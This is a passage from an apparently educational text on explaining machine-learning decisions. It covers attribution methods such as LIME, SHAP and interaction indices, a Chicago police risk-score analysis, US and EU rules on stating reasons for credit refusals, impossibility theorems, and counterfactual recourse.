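Sliwinski and colleagues computed their Chicago scores with an adapted version of this formula, using 398,684 records from the police department's Strategic Subject List. They scored the algorithm's eight inputs and six attributes that it did not use. The table gives their results for two men, whom the algorithm had rated 346 and 448.

| Attribute | Used by the algorithm | Value, man rated 346 | Influence | Value, man rated 448 | Influence |
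|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at latest arrest (decades) | yes | 1.8 | −66.35 | 1.8 | −52.3 |
| Times victim of a shooting | yes | 0 | 0.19 | 1 | 26.97 |
| Times victim of battery or assault | yes | 0 | 0.28 | 1 | 26.7 |
| Arrests for violence | yes | 0 | −0.21 | 5 | 133.28 |
| Gang affiliation | yes | 0 | −3.21 | 1 | 22.97 |
| Narcotics arrests | yes | 1 | 22.12 | 0 | −7.64 |
| Trend in criminal activity | yes | 0.3 | 9.37 | −0.6 | −15.13 |
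| Weapons arrests | yes | 0 | −0.08 | 0 | −0.89 |
| Female | no | 0 | −6.37 | 0 | −6.4 |
| Race | no | white Hispanic | 38.55 | Black | 25.05 |
| Weapons arrest in past 10 years | no | 0 | −0.56 | 1 | 25.98 |
| Drug arrest in past 10 years | no | 1 | 21.97 | 0 | −6.31 |
| On parole | no | 0 | −0.9 | 0 | −0.94 |
| Year of latest police contact | no | 2016 | 45.32 | 2016 | 46.2 |

For the man rated 346, the two largest positive scores belong to the year of his latest police contact and his race, neither of which the algorithm used. For the man rated 448, race scores higher than gang affiliation, which the algorithm did use. Anyone given one of these columns as an explanation would conclude that the police had counted their race against them.

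Because the ratings aren't yes-or-no outcomes, Sliwinski and colleagues replaced the formula's factor of +1 or −1 with the difference between the other person's rating and the man's own. They set race to 1 for people of his race and to 0 for everyone else. People of his race therefore add nothing to the race score, and people of other races add to it when their rating is lower than his. So a score of 38.55 means that comparable people of other races mostly had lower ratings. The correlation between race and the algorithm's inputs can explain this difference.

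A second reason race has a positive score for both men may be that both have high ratings. With the new factor, the sixth axiom no longer holds. Even if ratings were random, a man with an above-average rating would get positive scores for whatever he has more of than other people and negative scores for whatever he has less of. The column for the man rated 448 fits this pattern, since every attribute with a value of 0 has a negative score. His −7.64 for narcotics arrests would mean that more arrests lower the rating. But a newspaper analysis that Sliwinski and colleagues cite found that every input to the algorithm except age pushed ratings up.

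A better formula could remove the second problem but not the first. Two algorithms could give all 398,684 people the same ratings even if one ignores race and the other uses it only for combinations of attributes that nobody in the records has. Any measure computed from the records alone must give both algorithms the same scores, so its scores can't show which one uses race. An analyst who can run the algorithms can find the difference by changing the race in a record, as in QII, although she may have to try unusual records.

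### What a single weight can't express

A linear explanation has only one weight for each feature, even when the explainer has full access to the model. *High Dimensional Model Explanations* (Patel, Strobel and Zick, 2020) gives the example of a film review containing "it is not a bad movie", which the model classified as positive. LIME gave strongly negative scores to both "not" and "bad", although the model classifies the review as negative if either word is removed.

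Some made-up numbers show how this can happen. Suppose a model gives a text 0 if it contains neither word, −1 if it contains only one of them, and +1 if it contains both. Adding "not" lowers the output by 1 if "bad" is absent and raises it by 2 if "bad" is present. A linear surrogate has to average the two effects. If each word appears independently in a share *p* of the variations, the best-fitting weight for "not" is

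$$-(1-p)+2p=3p-1$$

and "bad" gets the same weight. With *p* = 0.9 the weight is 1.7, with *p* = 0.5 it is 0.5, and with *p* = 0.2 it is −0.4. The same word in the same review can come out as praise or as criticism, depending on how the software generates its variations. None of these weights is a mistake in the calculation. The word simply has two different effects, and a single weight has to stand for both.

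### Scores for pairs of features

Adding a term for the pair can fix this. In the made-up example, a formula with −1 for "not", −1 for "bad" and an additional +3 when both appear reproduces all four outputs. A writer could put the formula in a sentence most people would understand: each word alone makes the review sound worse, but together they make it sound better.

Patel and colleagues generalise this. Let *v*(*T*) be the change in the output when the features in *T* take the person's own values and all others keep some baseline value. The interaction of features *i* and *j*, given *T*, is what they add together minus what each adds alone. Patel and colleagues average this over every set *T* that contains neither feature:

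$$I(i,j)=\frac{1}{2^{\,n-2}}\sum_{T\subseteq N\setminus\{i,j\}}\bigl[v(T\cup\{i,j\})-v(T\cup\{i\})-v(T\cup\{j\})+v(T)\bigr]$$

This is the Banzhaf interaction index, and similar formulas exist for groups of three or more features. A positive score means that the features have a larger effect together than separately, and a negative score means that their effects overlap. The index would therefore distinguish the bank that requires both old age and a high income from the one that accepts either.

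Patel and colleagues show that only this index satisfies four axioms. Renaming the features can't change the scores (symmetry), and a larger joint effect must produce a larger score (monotonicity). The score for all features together must equal the joint effect that no smaller group accounts for. If an analyst merges two features into one, the merged feature must receive the sum of their scores, a requirement that Shapley values don't meet. This last axiom matters for text, where one program might treat "isn't" as one word and another might split it into "is" and "n't".

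The index's scores are also the coefficients of the pairs in a best-fit formula. The formula has terms for single features and pairs, and it is fitted to the model's outputs for all combinations of features, with each combination weighted equally.

Adding up the scores still doesn't give the model's output. In the "not bad" example, the index gives 3 to the pair and 0.5 to each word, because the scores for single words come from a separate fit without pairs. These scores sum to 4, but the model's output is 1. The coefficients −1, −1 and +3, which do sum to 1, would work better in a written explanation.

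Other measures give the same pair different scores. Patel and colleagues consider a model whose output is *c* if three conditions all hold and 0 otherwise. For the first two conditions, their formula gives *c*/2 (the paper prints *c*, which seems to be a mistake). An index based on the Shapley value gives *c*/3 if the analyst stops at pairs, and 0 if she also scores groups of three. QII for the two conditions as a set gives 0, because the output is 0 without the third.

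Interactions can also far outnumber features. A model with 17 features, such as the German credit model, has 136 pairs and 680 groups of three. Koriche and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that people can handle only four or five interacting variables at once. Somebody would have to choose which few interactions to mention, and the axioms provide no rule for choosing. Computing all the interaction scores also takes longer than computing scores for single features, which Patel and colleagues name as the first problem with their index.

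### Fidelity and relevance

Koriche and colleagues keep one weight per statement but ask what a good linear explanation should achieve. They distinguish two kinds of error. Outputs lie between −1 and +1, and in a yes-or-no case these two values represent the two decisions.

The fidelity error is the surrogate's average squared error over the variations *z*:

$$F(w)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(w\cdot z-f(z)\bigr)^2\Bigr]$$

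Despite its name, this error concerns model faithfulness, not score fidelity.

The relevance error looks only at variations that the surrogate can't tell apart from the case itself:

$$R(w)=\mathbb{E}\Bigl[\tfrac14\bigl(f(z)-f(x)\bigr)^2\;\Big|\;w\cdot z=w\cdot x\Bigr]$$

Suppose the explanation for an approval consists of "income of at least $65,000" and "debt at most 30% of income". If the model refuses 2% of the applicants who meet both conditions, the relevance error is 0.02. Unless some weights cancel out, this error depends only on which conditions the explanation includes, not on the size of their weights. It is therefore a good test for a list of reasons, while the fidelity error is a better test for predictions of what would happen if something changed.

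Koriche and colleagues require the surrogate to reproduce the model's output for the case exactly, which they call anchoring, and to use no more than a fixed number of statements. They offer an exact method and a faster approximate one. They compared both with LIME on neural networks trained on 16 datasets, using ten cases from each, five weights per explanation and 5,000 variations per case. Their two methods performed almost identically. The table compares the exact one with LIME on six of the datasets:

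| Dataset | Fidelity error, LIME | Fidelity error, exact method | Relevance error, LIME | Relevance error, exact method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit approval | 0.108 | 0.107 | 0.043 | 0.007 |
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.095 | 0.106 | 0.137 | 0.070 |
| Heart disease | 0.161 | 0.162 | 0.124 | 0.070 |
| Census income (Adult) | 0.144 | 0.152 | 0.136 | 0.094 |
| California house prices | 0.019 | 0.020 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
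| Medical charges | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 |

LIME had lower fidelity error on 14 of the 16 datasets but higher relevance error on 15, with a tie on medical charges. On the credit data, the model's decision differed for 4.3% of the variations that matched LIME's explanation and 0.7% of those that matched the exact method's.

Koriche and colleagues attribute LIME's advantage in fidelity to the fact that its surrogate doesn't have to match the model's output for the case being explained. In all 160 tests, the surrogate's output for that case differed from the model's, and in 7 of the 80 tests with yes-or-no decisions it was closer to the opposite decision. An applicant who was refused could therefore receive an explanation whose weights add up to an approval.

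The comparison is limited because Koriche and colleagues ran LIME with its default settings and judged it partly on a measure that their own methods aim to improve. Results also varied widely from case to case. On the reoffending data, LIME's relevance error over ten cases was 0.137, with a standard deviation of 0.239. But the direction of the difference was the same on nearly every dataset, so it is unlikely to be chance. None of the methods handles interactions. Koriche and colleagues suggest treating products of statements as extra statements, but leave this for future work.

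### Why explanations of the same decision differ

Two analysts can get different weights for the same decision without either making an error, for example because they chose neighbourhoods of different sizes. Sliwinski and colleagues compared their measure, a version of LIME and an older method called Parzen on 12,156 small photographs of happy and sad faces, with every pixel as a feature. When they made the neighbourhood very small, the map of scores was almost a copy of the photograph. When they made it very large, LIME's map became noisy, because LIME was in effect fitting a single linear classifier to all the faces. They settled on sizes in between, but LIME's map still looked more "shattered" than the others, and for a tilted face none of the three methods gave a meaningful result.

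Koriche and colleagues also varied the width of the neighbourhood. The software flipped each statement with a probability of one half in the widest neighbourhood and flipped about one in seven in the narrowest. Narrowing the neighbourhood cut the relevance error on the census data to about a third. It didn't help on the reoffending data, perhaps because that model was inaccurate and had little local pattern to find.

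The choice of baseline can also change a feature's score, as with the boy in the simulated shipwreck, even when the model is linear. Patel and colleagues mention two natural baselines for a loan applicant: a person with nothing in the bank and a person with average savings. Suppose a linear formula awards three points per $1,000 of savings, and the applicant has $2,000 while the average is $5,000. The applicant's savings contribute +6 points compared with an empty account and −9 compared with the average. A letter could therefore truthfully say that the savings helped or that they hurt, even though the formula is the same.

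Agreement between methods is reassuring only if they could have disagreed. On the Chicago records, the scores from Parzen and from Sliwinski and colleagues' own measure pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of at least 0.94 over more than 8,000 people. Both methods used the same records and had no access to the algorithm, so neither could be used to correct the other's results about race.

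More computing power doesn't solve the problem either. Koriche and colleagues tested the methods on four datasets, with between 100 and 100,000 variations per case. On all four, their own methods had a lower relevance error with 100 variations than LIME had with 100,000. They also cite earlier studies which found that LIME and similar methods can give very different explanations for two nearly identical cases, and that people can manipulate the results. A lender could manipulate an explanation to leave out an awkward feature.

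## Turning scores into stated reasons for a refusal

US law doesn't let a lender leave out an awkward feature if it was one of the main reasons for refusing credit. Congress amended the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1976 so that refused applicants could learn the "principal reasons" for the decision, so lenders have been turning scores into short statements for decades. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, a 2026 preprint, argues that lenders who must explain themselves have less room to discriminate, but only if the reasons they give are faithful to the decision. Otherwise a lender could refuse someone because of their race and name a harmless factor instead.

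### What a refusal notice must contain

The details are in Regulation B, issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under *§ 1002.9 Notifications*, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant. The notice must either give specific reasons or tell the applicant how to ask for them within 60 days. A lender can't simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet its internal standards.

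The official commentary, the CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender considered or scored. If the age of the applicant's car was a principal reason, the notice must include it, even if the applicant can't see how it relates to repaying a loan. But the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

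A lender that used a credit bureau's score also has to disclose up to four key factors that lowered that score, or five if one of them is the number of recent inquiries. These factors don't replace the reasons for the lender's own decision, which may be different, so an applicant may receive two lists in one letter.

### One applicant, two sets of reasons

Many lenders use a scorecard, which awards points for each factor and approves applicants whose total reaches a pass mark. The commentary describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons. Both pick the factors on which the applicant's points fall furthest below an average. One uses the average for applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants. Other methods are acceptable if their results are substantially similar to those of either method.

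In the following invented example, the pass mark is 200 and the applicant has 180 points.

| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 40 | 46 | 6 | 60 | 20 |
| Credit card use | 30 | 45 | 15 | 40 | 10 |
| Length of credit history | 35 | 39 | 4 | 50 | 15 |
| Recent inquiries | 25 | 34 | 9 | 27 | 2 |
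| Length of employment | 50 | 38 | −12 | 45 | −5 |
| Total | 180 | 202 | 22 | 222 | 42 |

If the lender gives two reasons, the first comparison produces "credit card use" and "recent inquiries", and the second produces "payment history" and "length of credit history". The two letters share no reasons, although the applicant and the scorecard are the same and the lender followed an accepted method both times.

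If the lender gave four reasons, both letters would list the same four factors in different orders. But the second letter would then include recent inquiries, where the applicant was only two points below average. The applicant also can't tell which comparison the lender used. The sample letter for credit scoring in the CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* gives reasons why the applicant "did not score well compared with other applicants", but doesn't identify those applicants.

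On a scorecard, Shapley values give the same answer as these methods. Because the points simply add up, a factor changes the total by the same amount whichever order the factors come in. The Shapley value of factor *j* is therefore

$$\phi_j=p_j-\bar p_j$$

where *p*ⱼ is the applicant's points and *p̄*ⱼ is the average in the comparison group. These are the shortfalls in the table with the sign reversed. SHAP thus reproduces either set of reasons, depending on the comparison group the lender gives it.

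### Models without a points table

In a machine-learning model, heavy credit card use might count for more if the applicant has also missed payments, so card use has no fixed number of points. Nair, Feng and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo (2022), in *Explaining Adverse Actions in Credit Decisions Using Shapley Decomposition*, note that explaining a refusal becomes difficult even for a linear model once it includes such interactions. They worked out an approach for models with simple interactions and showed that it generalises to Baseline Shapley. This existing method compares the applicant with one particular record and only requires running the model on combinations of their values.

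Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, apply this method with successful applicants as the comparison. They start with a successful applicant's record and replace its features, one group at a time, with those of the refused applicant. For any set *S* of groups already replaced, the effect is

$$v(S)=f(x_S,r_{-S})-f(r)$$

Here *f* is the estimated risk, *x* is the refused applicant and *r* is the successful one. The Shapley value averages each group's added effect over all orders of replacement. Sudjianto and Burakov repeat this for many successful applicants and average the results. They can compute the values exactly because, with six groups, each comparison needs only 64 runs of the model.

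### How well the tools perform

FinRegLab, a US nonprofit, and researchers at Stanford ran the broadest test of such tools. *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner and Spiess, 2023) evaluated tools from seven companies and open-source tools. All the companies analysed the same four models, which ranged from logistic regression to a neural network with hundreds of features. The data were real US credit records from 2009 to 2017. Four companies also brought models they had trained on these data.

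Blattner and Spiess judged the tools on fidelity (whether they reliably found features related to a model's predictions), consistency (whether different tools found the same features) and usability (whether the results helped with a practical task). Some tools found relevant information for refusal notices and for the study's other two subjects, fair lending and risk management. But no tool performed best on every task, so a lender can't rely on its choice of software alone.

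The study provides less evidence about how to word the reasons, because the credit bureau required the researchers to mask some feature descriptions. The companies had only basic information about what those features meant, and a lender can't write an accurate reason for a feature whose meaning it barely knows.

Sudjianto and Burakov tested two ways of choosing the comparison group. They simulated credit records and trained a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, to predict default. The model refused the riskiest 20% of applicants. In each of five runs, they explained 400 refusals by comparing each person with 50 applicants who had narrowly passed. They either drew these 50 at random or chose the ones the model treated most like the refused applicant.

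Switching from the random comparison group to the similar one changed the leading reason for 32% of the refused applicants. Sudjianto and Burakov simulated the data, so they also knew the true risk formula. Replacing the trained model with that formula, while keeping the random comparison group, changed the leading reason for only about 7%. The choice of comparison group therefore mattered much more than the model's errors. The percentages depend on how they built the simulation, so a real lender might see more or fewer changes.

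The table shows their most striking case. The applicant had missed a payment a month earlier, had one account at least 90 days overdue, and was using 53% of the credit available on credit cards and other revolving accounts. The scores are in log odds, and positive scores count against the applicant. A total of 1.76 means that the odds of default were almost six times as high as in the comparison group.

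| Group of features | Compared with random applicants who just passed | Compared with similar applicants who just passed |
|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | +1.87 | +0.61 |
| Revolving credit | −0.07 | +1.14 |
| Age of credit file | +0.40 | 0.00 |
| Recent applications for credit | −0.18 | +0.02 |
| Instalment loans | −0.13 | −0.01 |
| Public records | −0.13 | 0.00 |
| Total gap | 1.76 | 1.75 |

The random group also used 53% of its revolving credit on average, so the applicant's usage didn't stand out. Only 54% of that group had missed payments. In the similar group, everyone had missed payments but average usage was 27%, which made revolving credit usage the leading reason. Sudjianto and Burakov chose this case because the change was unusually large.

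Both groups consist of people who just passed, as in the commentary's first method. The random group follows that method more closely, because the commentary doesn't mention selecting applicants for similarity. A lender that selected them this way might struggle to argue that its results were "substantially similar" when a third of the leading reasons changed. Yet many refused applicants would probably learn more from the similar group, since it shows why people with records like theirs got the loan.

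These scores explain the gap between two estimates of risk, not how much evidence a feature provides about default. Sudjianto and Burakov measure that evidence by comparing the odds of default with and without knowing the feature, given everything else in the record. Learning about this applicant's revolving credit almost tripled the odds, but a notice based on the random group would not have mentioned it. That omission is consistent with Regulation B, which requires the reasons for the refusal rather than the best evidence that someone will default.

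### From a column of scores to a few phrases

Once a lender has chosen a comparison group, it still has to turn the scores into a notice. The first loss has already happened by then, because the scores don't show interactions. Under the AND and OR lending rules from the start, a young applicant on a low income would receive the same two reasons, age and income. (US law also restricts the use of age in lending, so a real bank could not freely use such rules.)

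The lender next groups related features. Suppose a model has three measures of missed payments, each with a score of 0.2, and income has a score of 0.3. Income ranks first when the features are ranked separately, but grouping the missed-payment measures puts them first with 0.6, if their effects add up. Without grouping, missed payments could also take up three of the four reasons.

Grouping also avoids contradictory records like those with Mr Y's two schooling entries. Sudjianto and Burakov replace credit limit, balance and the share of the limit in use together, because these determine one another. As in QII, they compute one score for the whole group instead of adding up separate scores.

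But a group's score doesn't show which of its features to name. A high score for revolving credit could mean that the balance is too high or the limit too low. Working with real home-equity loan records, Sudjianto and Burakov sorted 21 features into six groups and put five of the features under missed payments. An applicant given "missed payments" as the reason would know that something was wrong with their payment record, but not whether the problem was how often they paid late, how late they paid or how recently.

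Ranking the groups discards the size of the scores and everything in the applicant's favour. In the comparison with random applicants, missed payments scored 1.87 and the age of the credit file 0.40, but a notice would list the two reasons as if they mattered equally. The applicant also wouldn't learn that their other features partly offset the missed payments.

Finally, the lender matches each group to a phrase, often from a list of standard "reason codes". The CFPB's first sample form has 23 phrases to tick, including "length of employment" and "excessive obligations in relation to income", plus a space for other reasons. None of them describes using a large share of one's credit limit, since the phrase about obligations compares debts with income. When no phrase matches the factor the lender used, the CFPB requires the lender to write in that factor rather than tick the closest phrase.

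Even an accurate phrase can mislead applicants. In the comparison with random applicants, the second-largest reason for the refusal was the age of the credit file. This applicant's oldest account was more than 24 years old, while the average in the comparison group was under seven years. Sudjianto and Burakov had deliberately designed the simulation so that a young file lowers the risk for people who use much of their credit.

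"Limited credit experience" would be false here. "Length of credit history" would be true, and the commentary allows it because lenders don't have to say how a factor affected the decision. But the applicant would almost certainly think their history was too short. Requiring the lender to write "your credit history is too long" would avoid this misunderstanding, and might also prompt the lender to ask whether its model made sense.

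### What changed in 2025 and 2026

The CFPB had also published guidance about algorithms. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, under Circular 2022-03 lenders could not excuse a failure to comply by saying that their technology was too complicated or opaque to understand. In Circular 2023-03, the CFPB (2024) said that lenders using AI could not rely on the sample checklist when its phrases didn't accurately describe their reasons.

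The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance*. This removed the explicit statements about AI, but Regulation B still requires specific principal reasons, with no exception for complex models. The commentary on the sample forms also still forbids ticking the closest phrase.

A larger change followed on 22 April 2026, with a final rule that removed the "effects test" from Regulation B, as described in the CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The CFPB now says the Act does not cover disparate impact, which is harm to a protected group from a policy that looks neutral. The rule took effect on 21 July, according to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026). The CFPB's summary mentions no change to refusal notices.

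The notices may matter more as a result, because applicants who suspect discrimination now have more reason to look for signs that the lender treated them differently on purpose, and the stated reasons are among the few pieces of evidence they receive. But a model can disadvantage women through other inputs, as the income classifier in the QII experiments did without access to gender. A notice would accurately list those inputs, so it can't reveal much about the disadvantage.

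### What European law asks for

The leading EU case on explaining automated credit decisions is C-203/22, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The customer asked for an explanation under the General Data Protection Regulation, which gives people a right to meaningful information about the logic of certain automated decisions.

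In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that a company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation. People need to understand which of their data the company used, and how, so that they can challenge the result. The Court suggested that telling them how far different data would have changed the outcome might be enough. A company that claims the information is a trade secret has to give it to the authority or court, which then weighs the competing interests.

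A US notice would probably fall short of this standard. "Length of credit history" identifies a factor but doesn't explain how the lender used it. A full table of SHAP scores might also fail if the customer couldn't understand it.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most credit scoring of individuals. The organisation making the decision must clearly explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, so for fully automated refusals it may add little to the Court's ruling. It could matter more when a bank employee makes the final decision using a score. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 86 would apply from 2 August 2026. Legislators have since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, which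 leaves some doubt about when people can rely on this right in credit cases.

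## Whether a high score tells a person what to change

The Court of Justice suggested telling people how different data would have changed the outcome, which a list of the most influential features doesn't do. A refused applicant may want to know which features influenced the decision, which change would reverse it, and which change they can make. Attribution scores cover only the first of these, but many applicants will read them as advice.

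Age and income have equal influence under both lending rules introduced at the start, but only the OR rule would let a young applicant with a low income reverse the refusal by finding a better-paid job.

Sometimes nothing the applicant does will help. *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (Cheon, Friedler and Ustun, 2024) gives an example with 160 people in which the most accurate model approves only people under 60 with savings of at least 60,000. The model will refuse a 65-year-old with small savings however much she saves. Yet redrawing age and savings from these 160 people, as in QII, gives each feature a score of 1/8, just as under the AND rule. A letter that named savings as a main reason would match her scores, but it might persuade her to save for years for nothing.

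### Why the scores don't show which way to move

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem extends well beyond a few awkward rules. Its main theorem covers attribution methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if the scores sum to the difference between the model's output for this person and its average output for a comparison group, the baseline. It is linear if, for any model that adds up a separate function of each feature, every feature gets the score it would get from its own function alone. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Integrated Gradients adds up the model's slope along a straight line from a baseline case to the person's own.

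The theorem also requires a flexible class of models. For any pattern the output might follow near the person's record, the class must contain models that follow that pattern there and continue in straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can meet this requirement. Finally, the feature must vary continuously around the person's value, and part of the baseline must lie outside the range of changes in question.

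Suppose an applicant earns $40,000 and wants to know whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower her chance of approval. She has only her scores, and she applies some rule to them, such as "a positive score means that more is better". Sensitivity is the probability that her rule detects a rising output when it does rise, and specificity is the probability that it detects a falling output when it does fall. Bilodeau and colleagues measure each on the model where the rule does worst. They prove that, for any rule she might use,

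$$\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}\le 1$$

Tossing a coin gives 1/2 + 1/2 = 1, so she can't be sure of doing any better than that.

For example, two models that use only income can both give this applicant an output of 0.5, even though the output around $40,000 rises with income in one model and falls in the other. Because the method is complete, the score for income must be 0.5 minus the average output over the baseline. That average also depends on people who earn far more or far less, so it can be 0.4 for both models. Income then scores +0.1 in both, and no rule that uses only the score can distinguish them. Because the method is linear, income keeps the same score if the models include other features that have no effect. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for every combination of a score and a local pattern, there is a model that has both.

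A positive score therefore doesn't imply that increasing the feature would help, and a score of zero doesn't imply that changing it would make no difference. Bilodeau and colleagues criticise a study of clinical trials for concluding that changing eligibility criteria with Shapley values close to zero would make no difference. The theorem doesn't undermine Mr Z's complaint about the arrest classifier, though, because it depends only on whether the classifier uses race at all.

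To test whether the worst-case theorem's bad cases come up in practice, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, one of them about credit approval. For 20 examples per dataset, they moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and checked which direction gave the higher output on average. Predictions of that direction from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost all the experiments. LIME and the plain gradient, which is the model's slope at the person's own record, sometimes did much better on tables of data, but on images every method was close to guessing.

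The theorem leaves several options open. All these methods get the direction right for linear models, and the gradient is reliable for small enough changes to any smooth model. More importantly, the theorem only restricts people who have nothing but the scores. Anyone who can run the model can change the income and look at the result. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that *n* random tests of one feature detect an effect with probability

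$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

where *ε* is the smallest effect worth detecting, *δ* is the range over which the feature varies, and *L* is the steepest slope the model can have. With *ε* = 0.01, *δ* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, five tests succeed 92% of the time. The number of tests grows exponentially when several features vary together, and ten features need roughly 20,000. A bank could manage that. An applicant with a letter can't run even one test.

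### Similar applicants, different advice

A bank could drop completeness and design scores that point towards approval. Fokkema, de Heide and van Erven (2022), in *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust*, show that this has a cost. They call a method recourse sensitive if its scores *φ*(*x*) always satisfy

$$\varphi(x)=\alpha\,(y-x),\qquad \alpha>0$$

where *x* is the person's record and *y* is some record the person could reach that has a good enough outcome. In other words, the scores must point in a direction that works, if there is one. A method is robust if a small change in the person's record never makes the scores jump.

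A hypothetical lender approves repayment periods of up to 12 months or at least 48 months, and applicants can change their request by at most 24 months. Someone who asks for 20 months must choose a shorter period, and someone who asks for 40 must choose a longer one. Between 24 and 36 months, either direction works. Unless the score jumps from negative ("shorter") to positive ("longer"), it must be zero somewhere in that range. An applicant at that point would conclude that the period didn't matter, although either a shorter or a longer one would get them the loan.

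Fokkema and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, there is always a continuous model for which no attribution method can be both recourse sensitive and robust. A model as simple as *f*(*x*) = *x*² is enough if the person wants to increase the output.

Van Erven and his coauthors took a practical example from his frustrating attempts to get a photo accepted for a Dutch railway card. They built a model that accepts a photo if the person and the background differ enough in brightness. For one rejected photo, darkening the background would have worked, but the maps from LIME, SHAP and several gradient methods were all flat and didn't show what to change.

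Unlike Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem, this one covers every attribution method, but the conflict it identifies is easy to avoid. A method can always provide recourse if its scores are allowed to change abruptly between similar applicants, and Fokkema and colleagues think recourse should take priority. They also suggest giving people a set of options. The applicant who asked for 30 months could be told that either 12 or 48 would be acceptable. The conflict doesn't arise for linear classifiers, because the nearest approved record changes smoothly with the applicant's own.

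*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated features can be faithful, stable and complete at the same time. The four-line proof relies on the "Rashomon property", the existence of different models that perform about equally well. The proof checker Lean has verified it.

### The smallest change that reverses a decision

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed telling people what change would have led to a different decision, instead of giving them a score. Their example is an applicant who earns £30,000 and learns that the lender would have approved the loan at an income of £45,000. Such a counterfactual explanation would also show which of the two lending rules applied.

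To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues search for an altered record *x*′ that gets the desired output *y*′ and stays as close as possible to the original record *x*:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

The computer increases *λ* until the output is close enough to *y*′. The distance *d* determines which changes count as small. Wachter and colleagues recommend

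$$d(x,x')=\sum_k\frac{|x_k-x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

where MAD*ₖ*, the median absolute deviation, measures how much feature *k* typically varies. This distance tends to leave most features unchanged, so the explanation stays short.

They tested it on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their earlier grade average, score on the LSAT admissions test, and race. The table shows which changes would have given one Black student an average prediction under three definitions of distance.

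| | Grade average | LSAT score | Race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's own record | 3.3 | 28.0 | Black |
| Squared differences, unscaled | 5.3 | 28.9 | white |
| Squared differences, scaled | 3.4 | 33.4 | white |
| Recommended distance | 3.3 | 33.5 | white |

The unscaled distance produces a counterfactual with an impossible grade average because grades have a much smaller range than test scores. Under all three definitions, the counterfactual also changes the student's race to white. The student can't act on that, but it proves that the network's prediction depends on race. A counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't prove that the network ignores race. The recommended counterfactuals for the three white students in the sample change only the LSAT score, although the same network produced their predictions.

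*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes necessary from sufficient reasons and divides each into types. It finds that nearly all existing explainers produce one type of sufficient reason, which applies to a single case. An applicant who receives one counterfactual may therefore miss other ways to reverse the decision. Wachter and colleagues recommend offering several counterfactuals.

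### Searching only among possible changes

A counterfactual may still require something the person can't do. Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, define recourse as the ability to change a model's decision by altering inputs one can act on. They look for the cheapest set of changes *a* that achieves this:

$$\min_a\ \text{cost}(a;x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x+a)=+1,\quad a\in A(x)$$

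The set *A*(*x*) contains only feasible changes. It excludes getting younger, giving up a PhD, or owning half a credit card. In a linear classifier with weights *w*, the second condition means that the changes must make up the missing points:

$$\sum_j w_j a_j\ge -\,w\cdot x$$

Ustun and colleagues turn this into an integer program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. They list the permitted values of each feature and give each value a variable of 0 or 1, so that the solver picks exactly one value per feature. In their experiments, the solver took less than a tenth of a second to find the easiest change or prove that none existed. Without that proof, a search that found nothing could have missed a possible change.

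The measure used to compare changes should reflect how hard each one is. One formula uses the share of people above the applicant. Moving from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income reduces this share from 50% to 45%, which gives a value of log(50/45), or about 0.11. Moving from the 90th to the 95th halves the share, from 10% to 5%, which gives log 2, or about 0.69.

Ustun and colleagues solve the problem repeatedly to produce a list of alternatives, which they call a "flipset". One person whom a model had refused credit could pay $790, or pay $515 and have one more month with a zero balance. Other items are less sensible. A flipset for a 28-year-old includes making one more payment 60 to 89 days late.

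The same method shows whether a model leaves some people without any way to change its decision. Ustun and colleagues tested this on data about 30,000 credit card customers, varying a setting that controls how many features the model uses. Accuracy hardly changed, but only some settings left everyone a way to change the decision. The obstacle was a feature recording whether the customer had *ever* defaulted on a loan. Ustun and colleagues suggest recording only recent defaults, so that people can eventually recover.

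For non-linear models, a linear approximation like LIME's could help find changes, but it couldn't prove that none exist.

### How many people receive reasons they can't use

Cheon and colleagues deal with non-linear models by running the model on the records a person could reach. The responsiveness score of feature *j* is the share of feasible changes to that feature that lead to approval:

$$\mu_j(x)=\Pr\bigl(f(x+a)=\text{approval}\mid a\in A_j(x)\bigr)$$

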